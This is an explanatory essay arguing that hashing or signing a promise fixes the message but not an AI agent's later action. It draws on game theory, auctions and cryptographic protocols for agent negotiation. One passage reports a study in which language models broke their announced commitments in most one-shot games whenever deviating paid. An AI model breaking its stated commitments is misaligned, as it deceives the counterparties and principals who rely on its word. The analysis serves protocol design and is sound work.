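# Why cryptographically binding a message does not bind an agent's future action

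## Two meanings of commitment

In cryptography, a commitment is a short string that fixes a message without revealing it, so that the sender cannot later claim to have chosen a different one. In game theory, a commitment is a step by which someone gives up an option, or makes it less attractive, so that others can count on what they will do. AI agents now have uses for both. An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a language model, that negotiates, pays or places orders for a person or organisation, its principal. Suppose agents A and B are about to trade. A writes "I will deliver", runs the sentence through a hash function, and sends B the resulting string. Later A reveals the sentence, and B checks that it gives the same string. The match shows B that A has not changed the sentence, but it does not bind A to deliver.

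B can be sure which sentence A picked and that A has not changed it since, but the string has no bearing on whether anything will arrive. People easily confuse fixing a sentence with promising to deliver something, partly because both are called "commitment".

The scene is only slightly ahead of current practice. In April 2025, Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents find each other, delegate and negotiate. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations had adopted A2A by 2026, and proposes stricter message formats for bargaining and auctions on top of it. In its sealed-bid format, an agent sends a commitment hash first and reveals the bid afterwards.

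### What a hash and a signature fix

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, and a good one makes it infeasible to find two texts that give the same string. A commitment scheme is a two-step protocol that can use such a function. The sender first fixes a hidden value, and later reveals it so that others can check it is the same value. In the hash version that Stanford University's *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3* (2023) describes, the sender takes a message m, picks a long random string r, and sends only

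c = H(m, r)

where H is the hash function. To open the commitment, the sender reveals m and r. Anyone can then recompute H(m, r) and compare it with c.

The scheme fails without the random string. Stanford University teaches its students that H(m) alone is not a commitment, because m may have too few likely values. B could hash "I will deliver" and "I will not deliver" and see which hash matches.

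Such a scheme must be hiding and binding. Hiding means that c reveals nothing about m. More exactly, if an efficient adversary chooses any two messages and the sender commits to one of them at random, the adversary cannot guess which one with a chance noticeably better than one half. Binding means that no efficient sender can produce a single c with two openings, (m₀, r₀) and (m₁, r₁), that contain different messages. The Stanford lecture compares c to a locked opaque box. Once Alice has handed the box to Bob, he can find only one value in it, whatever key she gives him later.

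Both definitions cover only c, m and r, not what the sender does afterwards. *Non-Delegatable Commitments* (Fuchsbauer, Garimidi et al., 2025) describes the standard guarantee in the same terms: a party commits to a value and cannot feasibly open the commitment to a different value. That value can be a sentence about what A will do next Tuesday, which the hash function processes like any other string. Committing to such a sentence produces a promise that stays hidden until A opens the commitment and that A cannot feasibly reword.

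A digital signature, by contrast, does not hide the message. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key and the message to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. According to *Digital Signatures*, from the US standards agency NIST, this gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the text and that nobody has changed it since. NIST's formal standard, *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, by Chen, Moody and colleagues, adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence, so the signer cannot easily disown it. This property, called non-repudiation, matters a good deal for agents.

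Agents already exchange signed digital objects under AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol. These objects leave an audit trail for each transaction, which helps when someone disputes a payment. If A signs "I will deliver", B can prove to an outsider that A made the promise. The signature shows only where the text came from. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) likewise says that signatures authenticate origin, but that neither signatures nor logs can prove in advance that an action will meet its conditions.

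### Schelling's sense

The game-theoretic meaning owes most to the American economist Thomas Schelling, who worked on the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for postwar Europe, and then spent three years in Washington reviewing foreign aid proposals. *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self* (Fontaine, 2024) traces his interest in commitment to those aid negotiations rather than to the nuclear strategy that later made him famous. Economists had long puzzled over what settles the price when one buyer faces one seller. There is usually a range of prices that both would prefer to no deal, and whatever price one side insists on, the other knows that it would give way rather than lose the sale.

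Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a class of tactics whose essence is "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". In its main example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants the seller to believe he will not pay more than $16,000. Saying so will not convince the seller, who knows what the house is worth to the buyer. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $18,000 would have left him $2,000 ahead, but with the bet it leaves him $3,000 behind. He would rather walk away at any price above $16,000, so the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer wins because he changed his own incentives and then only had to tell the seller the truth about them.

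Schelling saw a weakness in the bet. The seller could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from it, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, leaving the third party with nothing. A sacrifice is therefore irreversible only if no one can undo it, including people outside the original negotiation.

His example of a government negotiating with foreign partners involves no penalty. If the executive is free to accept whatever terms it can get, its partners will expect it to concede in the end, and it may well do so. If Congress has fixed the position by law, and plainly will not reconvene in time to change it, the executive has no power to concede, even if it would now prefer to.

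In both cases the other side has to find out. Schelling calls the tactic a needless surrender of flexibility unless the opponent can see and understand it. *Strategic moves and commitment*, a teaching text on game theory, gives the example of two drivers heading straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. One of them rips out the steering wheel and throws it from the window, which wins the game if the other driver sees it. The move must be observable, so a driver cannot merely claim to have done it. It must also be irreversible, so *Strategic moves and commitment* treats the game as unchanged if the driver has a spare wheel under the seat.

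Writers on AI agents have adopted this meaning largely unchanged. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines actors as committing when they bind themselves to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or significantly costly, and defines the commitment as credible when others believe they will follow through. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) reserves the term "commitment devices" for mechanisms that can enforce commitments, such as legal contracts, assurance contracts and escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the parties have met the conditions.

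*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes a model by the economist Ludovic Renou in which each agent first makes a commitment and then acts. A commitment in that model is the subset of its own actions that the agent still allows itself. A commitment in Schelling's sense, a strategic commitment, removes some of an agent's options or makes them worse to choose. A cryptographic commitment is a string computed from a message, and an agent can produce one without changing its options.

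### The exchange game

A small game can test whether a given device binds anything. A and B each hold 1 unit of something, and each chooses whether to deliver its unit to the other or withhold it. Delivering costs the sender 1 and is worth 2 to the receiver. They choose at the same time and play once. The table gives the payoffs, which measure how well each agent does by its own standards, with A's listed first.

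| | B delivers | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A delivers** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A withholds** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent that delivers its unit and receives its partner's ends with 1 − 1 + 2 = 2. An agent that keeps its unit and receives its partner's ends with 3, and one that delivers but receives nothing ends with 0.

A best reply is the action that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what the other agent does. If B delivers, A gets 2 from delivering and 3 from withholding. If B withholds, A gets 0 from delivering and 1 from withholding. Withholding is A's best reply whatever B does, which makes it a dominant action. The same is true for B. Two agents who care only about these payoffs therefore both withhold and get 1 each, although each would get 2 if both delivered. This pattern is called the prisoner's dilemma.

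The trade still fails if the agents take turns, with A moving first and B watching. Backward induction solves such a game by starting from the last decision and working towards the first. If A has delivered, B gets 2 for delivering and 3 for withholding, so B withholds. If A has withheld, B gets 0 for delivering and 1 for withholding, so B withholds again. A can foresee both choices, so A expects 0 from delivering and 1 from withholding, and withholds.

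If A and B can talk before the exchange, A might say "I will deliver." This is cheap talk, a message that binds nobody and does not itself change anyone's payoff. *Strategic moves and commitment* gives another example, in which a customer warns a company that poor service will bring a complaint. The customer would get −1 from complaining and 1 from staying quiet, so the customer won't complain. The company gets 2 from bad service and 1 from good service, so it serves the customer badly with or without the threat. Cheap talk can matter in other games, where the interests of speaker and listener are more closely aligned. In the exchange game, A would like B to expect delivery whether or not A means to deliver, so B learns very little from the message. Hashing the message appears to leave all eight payoffs in the table unchanged.

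Schelling described a game of this form in his essay and concluded that the players must either trust each other or be able to make enforceable promises. If they take turns, he says, only one of them needs to be able to give up the option of cheating, because the other can then safely move first. If they must move simultaneously, both need enforceable promises. Suppose the players take turns and B has lost the ability to withhold after A delivers. A then gets 2 for delivering and 1 for withholding, so A delivers. B delivers in return and both end with 2, which leaves B one unit better off for having lost an option.

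B's commitment here is conditional, since B must deliver if A does. An unconditional promise would be a mistake even if it were unbreakable. If A alone bound itself to deliver whatever B did, B's best reply would still be to withhold, and A would end with 0.

### Where the two senses run together

*Commitment schemes and strategic credibility*, an online tutorial (Heller, 2026), presents commitment schemes as a precise technological mechanism for credible commitment. According to the tutorial, a player who sends a cryptographic commitment becomes a Stackelberg leader, a player who moves first while the other watches and responds, without external enforcement or a trusted third party. If this were right, it would eliminate Schelling's problem of how to make a sacrifice irreversible.

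The tutorial's code shows where the claim goes wrong. One part hashes the word "Cooperate" with a random string and confirms that the word "Defect" fails the check. Another part calculates how much a leader gains in four textbook games and 500 random ones, assuming that the leader's action cannot change. Because nothing connects the two parts, a player could successfully open the commitment to "Cooperate" and then defect, and every check in the program would still pass.

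Secrecy is a further difficulty, because a leader gains when the follower sees the move, which is Schelling's requirement again. Heller counts hiding as an advantage because it keeps the leader's choice from coming out early, but it also keeps the follower from responding to that choice. In a game of chicken, a driver who hashes the word "straight" and doesn't reveal it gives the oncoming driver no reason to swerve.

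Heller reports that the value of commitment in the prisoner's dilemma is zero, which is correct for the unconditional kind the code computes. So even a hash that did fix the sender's action would not get anyone to deliver in the exchange game. The tutorial's argument is stronger for sealed-bid auctions, where the value inside the commitment can itself be the move.

Other authors merge the two meanings less openly. *Conditional Recall* (2025) surveys commitment devices from Schelling through legal contracts and reputation to cryptographic commitments to strategies, which it presents as a recent approach to the same problem, though it warns about code that its owner can modify after inspection. Wang (2026), in *AESP*, designs a protocol for agents that spend money under human control, and uses "commitment" for an agreement that both the buying and the selling agent have signed. The signatures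 stop either side from altering the terms alone, but escrow is optional, so the word covers agreements with money locked behind them and agreements without. A principal who reads "commitment" in a log could easily mistake one for the other.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) says of the instructions and agreements meant to govern an agent that "text alone cannot make it comply". This also applies to text that has been sealed or signed. In the exchange game, A gains 1 unit by withholding from a partner who delivers, and B's having A's hash and signature does not stop A from doing so. To bind the action as well as the message, A must add something that either makes the delivery happen or imposes a penalty for breaking the promise larger than the unit A gains.

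## What a sealed promise leaves open

Suppose A seals the sentence "I will deliver" in a commitment before playing the exchange game with B. Both agents then act, A opens the commitment, and B checks it.

### Commit, act, open, check

A sends B the string c = H(m, r), where m is the sentence stating A's promise and r is a random string. After that, A cannot feasibly reword the promise, but it still has its unit and can deliver it or keep it. Because c looks random, B cannot tell from it whether m is a promise, a refusal or something unrelated.

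Both agents then act. A's choice does not involve the commitment scheme, because A can withhold without using r or c. B chooses knowing only what it knew before, since A has not opened the commitment.

Next A may open the commitment by sending m and r, or it may send nothing. If A has withheld, it has some reason to stay silent, because opening would show B that it broke a promise. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2015) describes a game with a similar option. One player seals one of two choices in an envelope, the other player then chooses too, and the first player either opens the envelope or destroys it. The first player wins only by opening it and showing a choice that differs from the other's. The rules count destroying the envelope as a loss. The exchange game has no such rule, so A can leave c unopened forever without penalty. *Bayesian Persuasion and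 Cryptography* describes a related problem in which a sender who sees a result before releasing it can suppress unfavourable ones, even if every result it releases is verifiably correct.

A can also prepare for both outcomes by sending B two strings, one sealing "I will deliver" and the other "I will not deliver", and later opening whichever one fits. Each string is binding by itself, but B learns nothing from the pair about whether A will deliver. B can prevent this by accepting only one string per exchange, but it cannot prevent A from leaving that string unopened unless A is penalized for doing so.

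If A opens the commitment, B checks that the sentence and random string produce c. This check does not depend on delivery, so it passes whether or not A delivered the unit. B has to find out separately whether the unit arrived.

Cryptographers define binding with a game of their own, played against an adversary who tries to cheat. In the version that *On the (In)security of optimized Stern-like signature schemes* (2024) uses, the adversary produces one commitment, two values and an opening for each value. For a hash commitment, its chance of winning is

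Pr[ Check(c, m₀, r₀) = Check(c, m₁, r₁) = 1 and m₀ ≠ m₁ ]

where Check gives 1 for a valid opening. The scheme is binding if this chance is negligible for every feasible adversary.

The formula has no term for anything the sender does besides opening. If A seals the message "I will deliver", does not deliver, and then opens honestly, A has produced only one opening and has not won the binding game. The scheme has worked correctly even though B never received the delivery.

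### Why the best reply does not change

B might still hope that making the promise gives A a reason to keep it. We can test this by adding a message stage to the exchange game. The agents first send each other whatever messages they like, then each chooses to deliver or withhold. The payoff table stays the same.

When A comes to act, it has seen some history of messages and formed some estimate q of the probability that B will deliver. A's expected payoffs are

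- from delivering: 2q + 0(1 − q) = 2q
- from withholding: 3q + 1(1 − q) = 2q + 1

A gets exactly 1 more by withholding, whatever q is, so a message that changes q does not change that difference. Neither sum includes A's promise, so the result is the same whether A said "I will deliver" in plain text, signed it, sealed it, or said nothing. Opening the promise afterwards changes neither sum. The same arithmetic applies to B, so both withhold.

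Economists made this argument about ordinary talk long before anyone applied it to AI agents. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) give the example of Susan and Roberto, who each choose high or low effort in a joint project. Both get 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does. If only one works hard, that one gets 5 and the other gets 8. Susan tells Roberto that she will work hard and expects him to do the same. Roberto learns nothing about her plans from this message, just as the listener learns nothing from A's plain "I will deliver". Even if he believes her, she has no incentive to follow through, because low effort gives her 1 more whatever Roberto does, as withholding does in the exchange game.

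Farrell and Rabin argue that talk can affect payoffs even though it does not do so directly. Listeners respond to what they hear, and their responses change what everyone gets. If Roberto believed Susan and worked hard, her payoff would rise from 6 to 8. He should not believe her, because she would gain by deceiving him.

The same argument applies to any game in which payoffs depend only on actions. Exchanging public messages first does not change the players' available actions or payoffs. For neither player to have a reason to switch, their actions must therefore form a Nash equilibrium of the original game, in which each player's action is a best reply to the other's. When a game has several equilibria, messages may help the players settle on one, but they cannot hold the players to a combination of actions that is not an equilibrium. The exchange game's only equilibrium is for both to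 withhold.

In *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, Dodis, Halevi and Rabin analyse players who run a cryptographic protocol before playing a game, and warn that the protocol cannot "enforce" honest behaviour. A player caught cheating during the protocol still chooses its own move in the game, and can choose the most profitable one.

All this assumes that the table includes everything A cares about. If A minds breaking its word, or expects future partners to hear of the breach, its payoffs differ from those in the table.

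Language models don't always choose the action with the highest payoff, but they break promises easily. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six one-shot games. Each model had a publicly announced action, saw the other players' announcements, and then chose privately, with no penalty for changing course. The models departed from their announcements in about 56.6% of scenarios. In games with two actions, they took individually profitable deviations more than 70% of the time. Because the researchers assigned the announcements, the experiment did not test whether models would be more likely to keep promises they wrote themselves, though the researchers expect they would not.

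A receiver can also misunderstand a promise. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had three models play repeated games in which they announced an action before taking it. Some treated announcements as binding and others as cheap talk. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. In the exchange game, an agent that takes a valid seal as a guarantee of delivery and delivers in return gets 0 if its partner withholds.

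### A test for any device

A's decision depends only on which actions are available and what A expects to get from each. So a device binds A's action only if, when A chooses, it has removed an option or changed what A expects to get from one. A fine due next week meets this condition because A already expects it when choosing, but a rule that A can repeal before choosing does not.

A device can remove a player's option to withhold. Schelling mentions the time lock on a bank vault, which stops the staff from opening it early even if someone threatens them. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of a player who hands the game to an agent with irreversible instructions to play a particular strategy. If both A and B lose the option to withhold, they both deliver and get 2 each, even if neither trusts the other or wants to deliver.

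In the second case both actions remain, but anyone who withholds pays a fine of 2. The payoffs become:

| | B delivers | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A delivers** | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **A withholds** | 1, 0 | −1, −1 |

A now expects 2q from delivering and 2q − 1 from withholding, so delivering yields 1 more whatever B does. Both deliver, and nobody pays the fine. With a fine below 1, A would still have preferred to withhold, and with a fine of exactly 1, A would have been indifferent. A device that changes a payoff therefore passes the test but may be too weak to change the choice.

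The deposit rule in Hubáček and Yeo's *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts* also gives the figure of 2. Before the game, a player locks up a deposit equal to the highest payoff it could get anywhere in the game, minus the lowest payoff it could get under the agreed plan, plus 1. In the exchange game, if the plan is for both players to deliver, the deposit is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2.

The two devices can lead to different actions when circumstances change. Suppose another buyer offers A 3 for its unit after the promise. Delivering to B now costs A 3 instead of 1. If B delivers, A gets 2 by delivering and 3 + 2 − 2 = 3 by withholding and paying the fine. If B withholds, A gets 0 by delivering and 3 − 2 = 1 by withholding. Withholding is better by 1 in both cases. Under the first device, A would still deliver because it would have no choice.

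The effect of a fine also depends on its wording. Suppose an agent pays the fine of 2 only for withholding from a partner who delivered. If B delivers, A now gets 2 for delivering and 1 for withholding. If B withholds, A gets 0 for delivering and 1 for withholding. Each agent now wants to do whatever it expects the other to do, so the game has two equilibria, one in which both deliver and one in which both withhold. Talk could now help, because A's best choice depends on q, the probability it assigns to B delivering. A delivers if q is above one half.

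The test also explains cases where talk seems to bind. Farrell and Rabin ask why accounts of the prisoner's dilemma stress that the prisoners cannot communicate, when talking would not help them anyway. One reason they offer is that real prisoners might change the game by talking. One could threaten to kill the other for confessing, and the threat, if believed, would lower the payoff the other expects from confessing. A sealed promise fails the test because A still has the same two actions, with the same payoffs, when it acts.

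### Why sealing can weaken a promise

B can read a plain-text promise before acting, and in games where the agents' interests are closer, that alone can change what B does. But the hiding property prevents B from responding to the content of a sealed promise until A opens it.

B must behave almost identically whether it receives a seal on "I will deliver" or a seal on "I will not deliver". If it delivered noticeably more often after the first, anyone could tell the two seals apart by handing B a string and watching what it did. Hiding means that no efficient procedure can tell them apart, and B is an efficient procedure because it has to reply in a reasonable time. If A added in plain text that the string contains a promise to deliver, B would be responding to the plain text.

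Secrecy can undermine even a commitment that binds. Schelling imagines a society in which everyone accepts the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding, so whoever first attaches them to an offer wins. If the parties bargain by letter, the words bind the writer on signing, but the other side learns of them only when the letter arrives. A buyer could bind himself to pay no more than $16,000 while the seller binds himself to accept no less than $19,000, and there would be no sale, although both might have preferred one. A sealed promise in the exchange game is also secret, and unlike Schelling's oath, it does not bind the action.

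Later economists worked out how much a strategic commitment depends on the other side seeing it. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract between a principal and its agent can work as a commitment towards a third party who cannot see it. He found that it cannot if the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort and everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems between them. He reached a different answer when those conditions fail.

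Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the follower's view of the leader's move eliminates the advantage of moving first. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on allowing only equilibria in which nobody randomises. If players can randomise and the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium close to the one with a perfect view. This makes Bagwell's result less worrying for devices that the other side can see fairly well, but it doesn't help an unopened promise, because B can't see the content at all.

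Sealing can also protect A's reputation when A breaks its word. Schelling notes that staking a reputation on an offer requires publicity, because others must know both the offer and the outcome. If A seals a promise, breaks it and never opens it, others can see that nothing arrived but not what A had promised. They could decide to treat every unopened promise as broken, but then the pressure on A would come from their decision rather than from the seal.

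### What sealing does change

Games depend on information as well as payoffs, and sealing a promise changes who knows what, and when. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, split a game into two parts. The basic game contains the actions, the payoffs and the players' initial beliefs about anything uncertain that affects those payoffs. The information structure is the set of signals the players receive. Sealing changes only the information structure, but this makes a real difference in some games.

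One benefit of sealing messages is control over timing. In the experiments in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), the software collects a message from each of two agents in turn, then reveals both messages together before either agent acts, so neither agent can tailor its message to the other's. Without a trusted operator, two agents could get the same effect with a commitment scheme, in which both send sealed messages before either opens one. The messages in the experiments are non-binding and do not change the payoffs, and sealing them would not change that. Timing matters more in games whose rules treat the opened value as the move.

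Halpern and colleagues show that one can study such effects by asking how a sealed envelope would change the players' incentives, without modeling the cryptography. They prove that if a cryptographic game properly represents a simpler one played with envelopes, every Nash equilibrium of the envelope game has a counterpart in the cryptographic game, for players with limited computing power.

Secret messages can also help players coordinate better than public ones. Dodis and colleagues use a version of chicken in which each player either dares or chickens out. Both get 4 if both chicken out and 0 if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one player dares and the other chickens out. In the third, both randomise and expect 2.5 each. If the players toss a public coin to choose between the first two, each expects 3.

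A trusted mediator can do better. It picks one of three outcomes with equal probability (both chicken out, only the first player dares, or only the second dares) and privately tells each player only its own move. A player told to dare knows that the other will chicken out, so it expects 5 and has no reason to disobey. A player told to chicken out thinks the other is equally likely to dare or chicken out, so it expects 2.5 whether it obeys or dares, and again has no reason to disobey. Each player averages 3⅓. This arrangement is a correlated equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by ignoring their private advice. Dodis and colleagues prove that, given standard assumptions, two players with limited computing power can replace the mediator with a cryptographic protocol. In this game, keeping the advice private gives both players more than any public agreement to share out the ordinary equilibria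 equally.

However, the protocol cannot give the players the 4 each that they would get if both always chickened out, because either could then gain by daring. Hubáček and Yeo make mutual chickening out stable in a similar game by adding deposits that players can lose, but this changes the payoffs. *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, by Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, shows that in some two-player games no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without empty threats, which are threats a player would not want to carry out when the time came. A protocol that relies on such threats therefore has the same problem of binding a future action.

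Even a perfect mediator would not help in the exchange game. Suppose it privately advised A to deliver. A would estimate some chance q that B had received the same advice and would follow it. Delivering would be worth 2q to A and withholding 2q + 1, so A would ignore the advice.

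## When opening the message is the action

In some games, most clearly rock-paper-scissors and sealed-bid auctions, a sealed message does fix what its sender does. Why, then, should a sealed promise to deliver be different?

### A sealed move and a sealed bid

Suppose A and B play rock-paper-scissors by message, and the loser owes the winner 1. If they send their moves in plain text, whoever sends second can always win. So each first sends a commitment to its move, A to "rock" and B to "scissors", and they open the commitments only when each has the other's. Hiding stops B from choosing "paper" in reply to A's commitment, and binding stops A from switching moves after B opens. Both openings pass the check, and A has won because rock beats scissors.

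A plays rock by opening its string, because the rules define A's move as the value it opens. Once A has sent the string, rock is the only move it can still make. This would change if the agents sealed and opened their moves with the same cryptography, but then each sent a fresh move to a referee, who scored only those. A's string would still open only to "rock", but A could send the referee "paper".

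Even under the original rules, A can refuse to open the committed string once it sees that it has lost, unless silence counts as a loss, as it does in Halpern and colleagues' envelope game. Opening the string also doesn't transfer any money, so the loser still has to pay.

A sealed-bid second-price auction is similar. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so its best bid is what the item is worth to it. Suppose bidder 1 seals a bid of 5 and bidder 2 seals a bid of 10. Once both have opened their bids, the rules award the item to bidder 2 at a price of 5, and bidder 2 cannot claim to have bid 4. But bidder 2 still has the money and the auctioneer still has the item. If the item is worth anything to the auctioneer, each does better by keeping what it holds, as in the exchange game.

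### What a dishonest auctioneer can do

The auctioneer can also cheat earlier, when working out the price. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, start from the same two bids. An honest auctioneer charges bidder 2 the price of 5. A dishonest one invents a rival bid of 9 and charges 9. Bidder 2 sees only its own messages, which look the same as if someone had really bid 9. Akbarpour and Li had already shown that, without cryptography, the only revenue-maximising auction that makes honesty best for both bidders and auctioneer is one with rising prices. Such an auction can take any number of rounds.

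Ferreira and Weinberg's auction needs only two rounds. Bidders first send commitments to their bids, and the auctioneer forwards every commitment to every bidder. Then the bidders open their commitments, and the auctioneer forwards the openings. To invent a bid of 9, the auctioneer would now have to send bidder 2 a commitment to it before bidder 2 reveals its bid of 10. The auctioneer can still invent bidders, but must choose their bids without knowing what bidder 2 has bid.

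If the auctioneer had to open every bid it invented, binding would be enough to make fake bids unprofitable. A fake bid chosen before seeing the real bids acts as a higher reserve price, the lowest price at which the seller will sell, and an honest seller has already set the most profitable one. But no one can make the auctioneer open a bid, and the auction can't simply stop when one stays sealed, because a bidder may have lost its connection or an attacker may want to stall the sale. Restarting is worse, since the auctioneer has already seen real bids. So the simplest version counts an unopened bid as zero, and the auctioneer can exploit that by sealing a high fake bid and opening it only when it helps.

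In an example from Ferreira and Weinberg, one real buyer values the item at 1 or 2 with equal chance, and the reserve price is 1. An honest auctioneer earns 1. A dishonest one invents a second bidder and seals a fake bid of 2. If the real buyer opens a bid of 2, the auctioneer opens the fake bid, the tie goes to the real buyer, and the price is 2. If the real buyer opens a bid of 1, the auctioneer leaves the fake bid sealed and sells at 1. This raises average revenue to 1½.

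Their remedy is a fine for each unopened bid, which goes to the winning buyer. Call it k. When the real buyer opens a 1, the auctioneer can hide the fake bid and keep 1 − k, or open it and sell nothing. Average revenue from cheating is therefore

½ × 2 + ½ × max(1 − k, 0)

With k = ½ this is 1¼, so cheating still pays. With k = 1 it is 1, the same as honesty.

In this example the fine that works equals the reserve price. Ferreira and Weinberg prove that a fine of that size is always enough when buyers' values satisfy a condition called monotone hazard rate, which roughly means that very high values are rare. The proof considers two cases. If a real bid beats all the fake ones, hiding a fake bid can only lower the price and cost a fine. If a fake bid is on top, the auctioneer must hide at least one to make a sale. The buyer pays at most its value v, and after a fine equal to the reserve price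 r the auctioneer keeps at most v − r. Under the condition, v − r is never more than the buyer's "virtual value",

v − (1 − F(v)) / F′(v)

where F(v) is the chance that a buyer's value is at most v and F′(v) is its density. The economist Roger Myerson had shown that a truthful auction earns, on average, the virtual value of whoever wins. The honest auction already sells to the buyer with the highest virtual value, so cheating cannot beat it.

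Without the condition, there may be no fine large enough to prevent cheating. Suppose the chance that the buyer's value is at least x is 1/x, for every x from 1 up. Any single price then earns 1 on average. Now suppose the auctioneer seals ten fake bids, the lowest at 100 times the fine and each of the others at 100 times the one before, then opens those that the real bid beats and hides the rest. The buyer pays at least 9.9 on average, while the fines cost at most 0.1 because real bids are rarely high enough to trigger them. Cheating therefore earns the auctioneer at least 9.8 on average, compared with 1 for running the auction honestly.

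A fine is also only a promise to pay, and an invented bidder has no reason to keep it. In *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast*, Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni (2023) therefore have each buyer deposit the money as collateral with the commitment. Buyers who open their commitments get their collateral back, and the winner receives the collateral of those who don't. Everyone must also announce their messages publicly, for instance on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single party controls. With private messages, the auctioneer could ask one bidder to open, then send another bidder a fake commitment based on that bid.

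Ganesh and Zhang (2025), in *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments*, prove that for values with a monotone hazard rate, no deposit below the highest reserve price is enough. In their auction, a program on the blockchain picks the winners and computes the prices, so the auctioneer cannot change either once the bids are open. But a winner can still refuse to pay and forfeit the collateral. Ganesh and Zhang assume in a footnote that the program ensures a fair exchange and that the auctioneer hands over the goods.

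These results cover only cheating that bidders cannot detect, so they do not apply to an auctioneer who takes the money and openly keeps the item.

### A bid that nobody has to honour

Bidders, too, are held to their bids only if someone enforces the rules. In *Very Credible Auction*, Sornwanee (2026) considers online platforms that collect information from users and later decide whom to offer a product and at what price. In a first-price auction, the winner is supposed to pay its own bid. With two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each bids half its value in equilibrium, so a bidder with value 0.8 bids 0.4. If the platform is free to set the price afterwards, it can double the bid to infer the bidder's value and offer the product at 0.8, which the bidder accepts, gaining nothing.

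By bidding 0.4, the bidder implied it would pay no more than 0.4, but it would accept any price up to 0.8, so the limit was never credible. Sealing the bid would not have helped, because the platform would have opened a valid 0.4 and used it as information about the bidder. Sornwanee proves that when there is only one buyer, the platform offers a price of ½ regardless of the buyer's message, so the message is cheap talk.

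### A hidden rule with a proof

The poet Goethe once set a secret reserve price for a new poem, left the price with his lawyer, and invited his publisher to make an offer. He needed the lawyer because he could have changed a price he kept himself. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that amount. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) retell this story in *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms* and show how cryptography can replace the lawyer.

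A mechanism here is a rule that turns the players' reports into an outcome, such as who gets an item and what they pay. In the protocol, the designer first publishes a commitment to the rule, which keeps the rule hidden, and a zero-knowledge proof that it has certain properties, for instance that no player can lose by taking part or gain by lying. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The players then report their private information. Finally, the designer announces an outcome and a second proof that the hidden rule produces this outcome from these reports.

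In their simplest example, a seller has a hidden price. Say prices run from 0 to 15, the seller's is 12, and the buyer reports a value of 9. The seller must prove that the price is at least 10 without revealing it. In binary, 12 is 1100 and 10 is 1010, and the seller has sealed each digit of the price separately. A number is at least 1010 if, for each 1 in 1010, it has a 1 in the same place or in an earlier place where 1010 has a 0. The price passes because it has a 1 in the first place and another in the second, which makes up for the 0 in the third. A known procedure lets the seller prove that at least one seal in a given group contains a 1 without showing which. The buyer learns only that the price is above 9.

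The players' guarantee assumes that the designer has limited computing power, and it can fail with a tiny probability. If both proofs pass the players' checks, the designer fixed a single rule with the promised properties before anyone reported, and the announced outcome is the one that rule gives. A designer who announces a different outcome cannot produce a valid second proof, so the players will know.

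The proof covers the announcement, but the designer still has to carry out the outcome. If the buyer had reported 14, the seller would have opened the price of 12 and announced a sale, and every check would pass even if the seller then kept the item. Canetti and colleagues warn against confusing the cryptographic commitment with the game-theoretic one, though they add that in their paper the first implements the second. This assumes that a breach, once "known and hence punishable", is punished. They extend the idea to players who seal a whole strategy and prove that each move follows it, but only for players who would suffer severe consequences if caught in an inconsistency. If an agent in the exchange game sealed a strategy of delivering and then withheld, it would have no proof to show, so its partner would know of the breach but would already have lost its unit.

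### Where the binding force lies

A bound message binds an action to the extent that some party or program treats the message as the action. In rock-paper-scissors, the players agree to score the opened messages as their moves. In Ganesh and Zhang's auction, a program uses the bids to choose the winner and set the price, but no one treats a bid as the winner's payment. A stronger hash function does not make the action more binding, because that depends on whoever acts on the message.

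That party may have its own interests. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) warn in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that the mediators who carry out AI agents' commitments can exploit them. On a blockchain, for example, whoever assembles the next batch of transactions can often see what the other agents are about to do and insert their own trade just before or after.

One way to test any agent protocol is to ask whether the promised action would still happen if the sender opened its message correctly and then did whatever suited it best. If it would, the next question is who makes it happen and what they would gain by not doing so. If it would not, the message only describes an action that the sender may or may not take.

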